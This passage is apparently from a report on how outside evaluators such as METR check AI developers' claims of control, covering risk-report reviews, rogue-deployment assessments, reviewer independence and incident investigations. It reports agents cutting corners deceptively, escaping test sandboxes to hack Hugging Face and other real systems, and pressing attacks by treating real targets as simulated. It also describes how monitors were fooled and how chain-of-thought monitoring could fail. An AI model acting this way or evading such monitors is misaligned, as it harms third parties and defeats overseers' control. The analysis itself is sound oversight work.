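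The third claim, which METR reviewed in May 2026, was about automated research and development (R&D). AI that does most of the work of building better AI could produce new models faster than people can test them. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR received more non-public material for this review and reused some from the previous one.

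In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic was planning changes to the report, so METR wrote two versions of the review. It kept the same verdict in the second, which took the expected changes into account. The conclusion could still have been true, but Anthropic's argument alone didn't give readers good enough reason to believe it.

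### Low risk from weak models

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), covered its models as of 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system it called Model 2. Anthropic based its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that a severe misalignment affecting their behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably mitigate most of the harm from lesser problems.

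Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking a severe, hidden misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models had received, and its alignment assessment. Each reason on its own made it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall judgment of "very unlikely" depends on how well the four combine.

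Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a hidden problem exists, and each of the four reasons cuts those odds to a third. If the reasons are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four share a weakness, such as the possibility that models have learned to look good whenever somebody checks, together they may be worth little more than one reason, and the probability would be about 25%. Anthropic listed as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

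Its most revealing claim about control concerns the case where those four reasons are wrong. If a model were severely misaligned throughout and Anthropic didn't know, the company considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. A promise that the system "will remain under human control" would be a much stronger claim.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The review would fall short even of AAL-1 on the AAL scale, because an auditor at that level also tests the model. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

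METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

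That last point means a careful member of the public who read everything Anthropic had published would have overestimated the monitoring. The doubt about the methods is just as serious, because a verdict of "low" is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would probably have produced it for a riskier model.

A company can truthfully say that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe when the model isn't capable of causing one. That is different from claiming that the company can control the model. A six-week-old baby won't fall down the stairs even if the stair gate is open, so the baby's safety doesn't tell the parents whether the gate works.

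Some invented numbers show how quickly this kind of safety can disappear. Let the risk be the product of three probabilities:

- the model attempts something catastrophic: 10%
- it is capable enough to succeed if nobody stops it: 0.1%
- the safeguards fail to stop it: 50%

The total risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 20,000, which many people would call low. Now suppose a later model has the same tendencies and safeguards, but its chance of being capable enough is 50% rather than 0.1%. The total rises 500-fold, to one in 40. A company that had described the first figure as evidence of control would have been relying on the model's limited capability while paying its researchers to make models more capable.

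In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had already had this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. The review of Anthropic's report appeared about three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the following month. Nobody could safely apply the October verdict to the new model without first finding out how much more it could do.

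Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down its argument and giving it to METR, which could not have criticised it otherwise. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosures it did not have to make, including that it had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading during training and that, in one instance, unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have left both out.

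### When the reviewer sees more than the reader

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after Anthropic had given METR much more access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

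In May, METR could say that an argument about automated research was inadequate. In November, with a private version of the report and extensive internal data, it could suggest that the company might have got a specific fact wrong. If a company crosses its own warning threshold without realising it, it has a problem with control even if nothing bad has happened yet, because the threshold is meant to prompt people to act.

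The public, though, can check less of this than METR could. Alongside the review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted over half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

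Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgment on hard scientific questions as well as its honesty in reporting the evidence.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of dependence in September. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She also thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks investigators should first produce far more evidence about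 the risk itself.

Cotra seems right about broad claims such as "the risk is low", but less obviously right about narrow ones. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt a research job within 35 seconds is precise enough for an auditor to start checking now, since timing a shutdown doesn't require a mature science of AI risk.

### The Frontier Risk Report

All the Anthropic reviews began with something the company had written. METR began its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, with its own question about what could go wrong with the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. In particular, METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without any person's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to shut one down.

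This is closer to the question of control than anything in the risk reports. It also concerns companies rather than one model on the day of its release. Developers may use a strong model internally for months before they sell it, and some models are never sold, so a test before public release can come too late.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies decided which of their non-public information could be published. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the main findings.

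METR tested whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or rebuilding an existing program. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, skills a rogue deployment would need if someone were looking for it.

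**Motive.** METR looked mainly at real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and at cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The evidence for a motive is therefore mostly evidence that agents cut corners. Cutting corners could still start a small rogue deployment, for example if an agent launched extra copies of itself without asking because they would help with a task.

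**Opportunity.** The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

The researcher had an advantage over a model, though, because the monitors didn't cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR judged that if they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. None of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so METR thought defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models.

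The monitoring therefore depends heavily on models continuing to write out their reasoning. METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, but training can have that effect by accident. If a grader penalizes suspicious passages in the chain of thought, the model may learn to omit them and still do the suspicious thing. This is why Anthropic's later disclosure about grading matters. If a future model can plan without writing, or writes a harmless-looking plan while following another one, the monitors may do about as badly against it as they did against the researcher.

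METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority company effort to shut it down. The report came out two months after the period it covered, and METR thought agents would plausibly be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust in the coming months.

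METR didn't need the four companies' approval for the report, and called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any participant could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

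METR was open about needing good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so a customer can't use the report to choose the supplier with the best controls. METR still stood by its conclusions, and nothing in this list suggests that the central conclusion is wrong.

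The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR went beyond AAL-1 by looking at whole companies and at non-public models, but much of what it knew about the companies' internal practices came from the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, which could bring later work closer to AAL-2. No published review comes near the AAL levels at which an auditor could rule out deception by the company.

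### How much of a control claim have reviewers checked?

The best confirmation that these companies controlled their systems is METR's finding that, in early 2026, any of the four could have ended a rogue deployment by its own agents with a determined effort. This claim of controllability covers named companies, a rough date and a specific intervention, but it includes no time limit or failure rate. It also depends on the agents' limited abilities, so it is weak evidence of how well the companies' controls would work against stronger agents.

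The reviews have also weakened two other grounds that companies give for confidence, alignment assessments and monitoring. METR doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment in March, and by October did not think the company could confidently rule out misalignment. A researcher defeated monitoring with modest effort, and METR thought less of it after seeing the examples Anthropic withheld. Companies therefore should not cite alignment testing or monitoring as proof that a model is under control, though neither result means that a model is out of control.

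Reviewers have hardly examined the promises that matter most to an ordinary customer. These reviews all focused on catastrophic risk, which doesn't include harms like a deleted customer database. An agent could ignore its user's stop button once in every hundred attempts without changing METR's view of that risk. None of the reviews set out to measure how quickly a stop works, how often it fails, or whether a correction lasts after the agent restarts.

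Coverage is also uneven. Anthropic has had the most scrutiny in this series, partly because it published arguments that METR could challenge. A company that publishes no such arguments will seem to a careless reader to have fewer problems. Microsoft promised a superintelligence "designed to remain controllable", but it was not among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report.

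## How independent are the reviewers?

METR could look inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI only because all four companies agreed to it. A reviewer in that position can be perfectly honest and still depend on the company under review. How much it depends comes down to who holds five powers:

- choosing the reviewer
- paying for the work
- deciding what the reviewer examines
- deciding what the reviewer may publish
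- ending the arrangement

The choice of reviewer matters even when every candidate is honest. Suppose the coding agent's stop function has a fault, and three qualified reviewers use different methods, each with a separate 30% chance of missing it. If somebody else picks one of the three at random, the company has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the company can work out beforehand whose method would miss the fault and picks that reviewer, its chance rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³).

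Until recently, AI companies also tightly controlled what outside testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts with testers, which required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work and to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so testers needed permission even to tell readers which restrictions they had accepted. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers may still want to please it so that it hires them again.

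### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies offered better terms in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic took in six METR staff and gave them company hardware, a place to work and access to internal systems. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) details the conditions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's terms differ by reviewer. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

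| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and tools for each assessment; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Agreed topics for each reviewer |
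| Redaction | Only material in narrow, preset categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; for Transluce, also any result about an internal-only model |
| Delay | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Information from employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before publishing it |
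| Conflicts of interest | No shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it; a wall between the team and the rest of METR | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods; OpenAI vets Transluce's staff |
| Disclosing limits | METR may describe its access and criticise redactions | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

In practice, the reviewers differ most in their access. If a reviewer reads in a log that a stop signal once failed to reach a build server, and she has an employee's access, she can search for similar cases and ask the engineer who fixed the problem. A reviewer who has only a selected set of records must request more, so the company learns what she is looking for before it decides whether to provide them. Transluce partly addresses this by promising to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

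Anthropic says it withholds model architecture from evaluators because they also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident. It also says that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk, and that staff can share it with approval when it does. That seems reasonable for most questions about control, because a company can demonstrate that a stop mechanism works without explaining how it built the model.

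Redaction is harder to judge from outside. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has the final say on what counts as confidential, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the contents. Readers can then learn that something is missing and whether METR objects. OpenAI gave Apollo a similar right, and agreed not to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

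The most damaging restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because these are often a developer's strongest models, and promises to control them are most in doubt. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring complaints about access to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but customers and governments will see only the findings about released models.

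Goodfire's pilot is barely an outside review. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the pilot looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so it apparently wants to stay independent. METR has more freedom in its pilot. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

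Anthropic doesn't offer METR's terms to everyone either. It sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, and the other partners are still in the lower ones. When SecureBio, which studies biological threats, reviewed part of an earlier risk report, Anthropic could still veto or redact its review. Anthropic gave it 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 questions over two months, so an evaluator can learn a lot without having the right to publish it.

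Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and it wants a pooled fund or a government to pay them in the long run. Neither source of funding exists yet. For now, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but it has a lot to lose from a dispute with the company. Nonprofits depend less on Anthropic's money. Transluce accepts only computing costs and equipment for its pilot, and METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

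### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

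Anthropic published its terms a month later, and they address part of this. METR no longer needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and its team works under an enforceable contract. The objection about revocability still applies, because Anthropic describes the whole arrangement as voluntary. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those banks can't remove their examiners.

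METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In October 2026, it doubted Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, even though Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. That month it also reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A reviewer that only wanted to keep its hosts happy would hardly have published either. But social ties can also have subtler effects, such as making a friend's explanation sound convincing. Readers can't rule that out from METR's reports, and the obvious check is to have a team with no such ties examine the same evidence.

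### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilots

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research investigate for six days, and critics complained that the investigators had too little time and access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It proposed embedding evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's.

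By then, Dario Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. On 12 September, Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a much looser commitment, a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

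OpenAI's November pilots fall short of what Altman said. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the reviewers had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

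OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said reviewers can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought that was plausible, but noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, which had promised more.

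Altman set no date, so OpenAI can still keep his promise. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027, though the two organizations have not settled the details. The charitable reading will be much harder to defend if next year's reviewers also have to work from approved lists.

The episode also shows how little bargaining power reviewers have. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access". It was probably right to accept, because four months inside OpenAI should teach it far more than another test from outside, but OpenAI could presumably count on Apollo accepting for that reason.

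### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories pay their auditors

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire a private firm to audit their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of an alternative that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested with the state's pollution regulator.

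They took 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. The rest carried on as before. The new system worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no hold over the money.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
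4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. A clean report was therefore very weak evidence that a plant was clean. Even if every clean plant got a clean report, so did 52 of every 59 dirty ones, or 88%. A clean plant was then at most about 1.1 times as likely as a dirty one to get a clean report (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.88).

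Under the new system, auditors falsely reported compliance about 80% less often. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the firms' character. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters cut the most. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

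Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund under a formula based on, for example, how much computing power they use for training, and the fund would hire the reviewers. This is close to what Anthropic says it wants.

Re-checks would also work for narrow claims. Suppose a reviewer records 1,000 timed stops of the coding agent, and a second team checks the raw logs for 100 of them, chosen at random. If the reviewer had falsified 5% of the records, the second team would have about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The prospect of being caught would deter most people from falsifying records. A broad judgment such as "the risk is low" would be much harder to re-check.

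Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model. One of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also have a legitimate reason to vet people who will see their secrets. As a compromise, each company could veto a limited number of candidates on security grounds, with the reviewer then drawn by lot from the rest. Even with a single reviewer, someone outside the company could choose at random which systems to inspect and when.

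The Gujarat reform also depended on two things that AI lacks. Pollution is measured in known units against a legal limit, so an auditor's reading could be clearly wrong. The regulator could also order a plant to close, which is presumably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up once auditors told the truth. If METR reports that a developer's monitoring is weak, the developer may be embarrassed, but METR can't force it to act.

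The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI either. Nothing suggests that METR or Apollo invents results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, and both would lose their reputations if they were caught. The experiment is better evidence of what could happen later if developers can choose among dozens of paid reviewers who compete on price and convenience.

### What employees can tell a reviewer

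Employees often know which questions a reviewer should ask. For example, an engineer at the company that sells the coding agent might remember that the stop drills left out the build server, an omission a reviewer could miss for weeks.

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation that the company did not name. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's stated reason as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good commercial reasons to protect.

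The three researchers dispute this account. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, presents their side. The researchers said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to such people was part of his job. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

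Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, treat the firings as proof that companies can't police themselves, which goes further than the public evidence. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished useful candour or enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule. Both sides may be sincere, if the researchers thought their jobs covered conversations that OpenAI's procedures did not. Whoever was right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to tell a reviewer about the build server.

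OpenAI's rules for the pilots could add to that caution. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the source. Anthropic's encouragement to speak freely to METR is better for a nervous employee, though it doesn't provide legal protection.

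The law protects employees who go to the authorities much better than those who go to a reviewer. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California protects whistleblowers who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. From what was publicly known, Nolan concluded that the three researchers would probably not qualify for protection.

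Since January 2026, California has also had a law specifically for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It forbids them to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

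Suppose our engineer discovers that the agent's stop fails once in 100 attempts, although the company advertises one failure in 10,000. A deleted customer database falls far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe, so the act's protection for reports of catastrophic danger wouldn't help her. She could still go to the attorney general under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believes the advertisement is illegal. An embedded reviewer is the person best able to test the claim, but if she tells the reviewer instead, she has to rely on her employer's goodwill to keep her job.

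## What do incident reports reveal, and what do they leave out?

If that engineer keeps quiet, the public may learn about the faulty stop only after it fails visibly and someone publishes an incident report. An incident report describes a case in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it or acted outside its limits.

### What one failure can refute

Suppose a company claims that agents in its test environment cannot reach the internet. A single run that connects refutes the claim, even if a million earlier runs supported it. The claim about the coding agent allows one failed stop in 10,000 attempts, so a single failure in use wouldn't refute it. But the investigation afterwards might, for instance by finding that the stop never works when the agent uses a build server.

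A model can pass many tests and still fail in use if its testers never tried the conditions that make it fail. In 2026, some Claude models behaved badly in hacking exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet, and Anthropic's audits before release had not predicted how badly. Anthropic explained that it had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

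### Counting the incidents nobody publishes

A lack of reports is much weaker evidence than a report. The number that outsiders see is a product:

published incidents = true incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one firm has 20 incidents in a year, detects 90% of them and publishes every one it detects, so it reports 18. Another firm has 100 incidents, detects 30% and publishes 40% of those, so it reports 12. A customer who compared the two counts would choose the second firm, which had five times as many incidents. If that firm began to detect 90% and publish all of those, its count would rise from 12 to 90 without any change in its agents, and it would probably get bad press.

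Even the true number of incidents can mislead unless one also knows how much people used each firm's agents. If the first firm's agents had 20 incidents in a million tasks and the second firm's had 100 in 50 million, the second firm had more incidents but only two per million tasks, compared with the first firm's 20.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the share of incidents a company detects by comparing two separate searches. Say the company's monitor finds 30 incidents and an outside team finds 20, of which 12 are the same. The monitor caught 12 of the outside team's 20, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50, and both searches missed 12 of them. The estimated total is too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of incident.

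### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant them to work offline and separately, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they used an internal software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents were involved.

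Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools, and published an account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and made a public disclosure on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. By late August, it had learned that one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant what that team had seen was. Detection therefore has two stages. Someone has to see the behaviour, and someone with the authority to act has to understand it, which at OpenAI happened about seven weeks later.

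OpenAI's attempt to correct the system after the outage did not last. The agents had overloaded the software service, so OpenAI removed exposed credentials, closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service by 8 July, which incidentally erased the message board. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents regained internet access and set up a new board the same day. OpenAI didn't yet understand the problem, and it stopped the test runs once it did. Still, a company has less control if its corrections hold only after it understands the problem.

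OpenAI blamed its safeguards as well as the models. In much of its other work, it uses monitors that read its models' reasoning, but these did not run on the tests. OpenAI now requires the monitors for any training or testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Control Room can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, so staff may now take about 50 times as long to decide whether to pause a job as the system takes to halt it.

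OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that, apart from the redactions they identified, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI also defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier signs from late May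 and the six days after the incident period, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. May and June matter most for understanding why nobody acted sooner, and for those months readers have mainly OpenAI's account.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever done something similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) within a week, on 30 July.

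All three incidents came from hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the public repository's defences removed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped by itself when it identified the target as real. Anthropic later reran that case from several points and the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

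The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that caught them, Anthropic might not have searched, and outsiders would have had no reason to doubt that its tests were sealed.

The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of test runs it had overlooked, while gathering records for METR. It disclosed the incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. Preparing for METR's review thus raised the share of incidents detected, even before METR had examined anything.

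Anthropic then ran automatic scans over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first search had found three of the four, which would suggest that few are missing, but four is a tiny sample, and Claude did much of the reading in both searches. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The wider search caught that incident, so it was evidently less prone to this error, but a similar error could have hidden other incidents.

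Anthropic changed its explanation too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had edited the transcripts to make the surroundings look more real and watched what the models did. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking until the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic was still right to publish quickly, but the first explanation of an incident deserves much less trust than the first list of facts.

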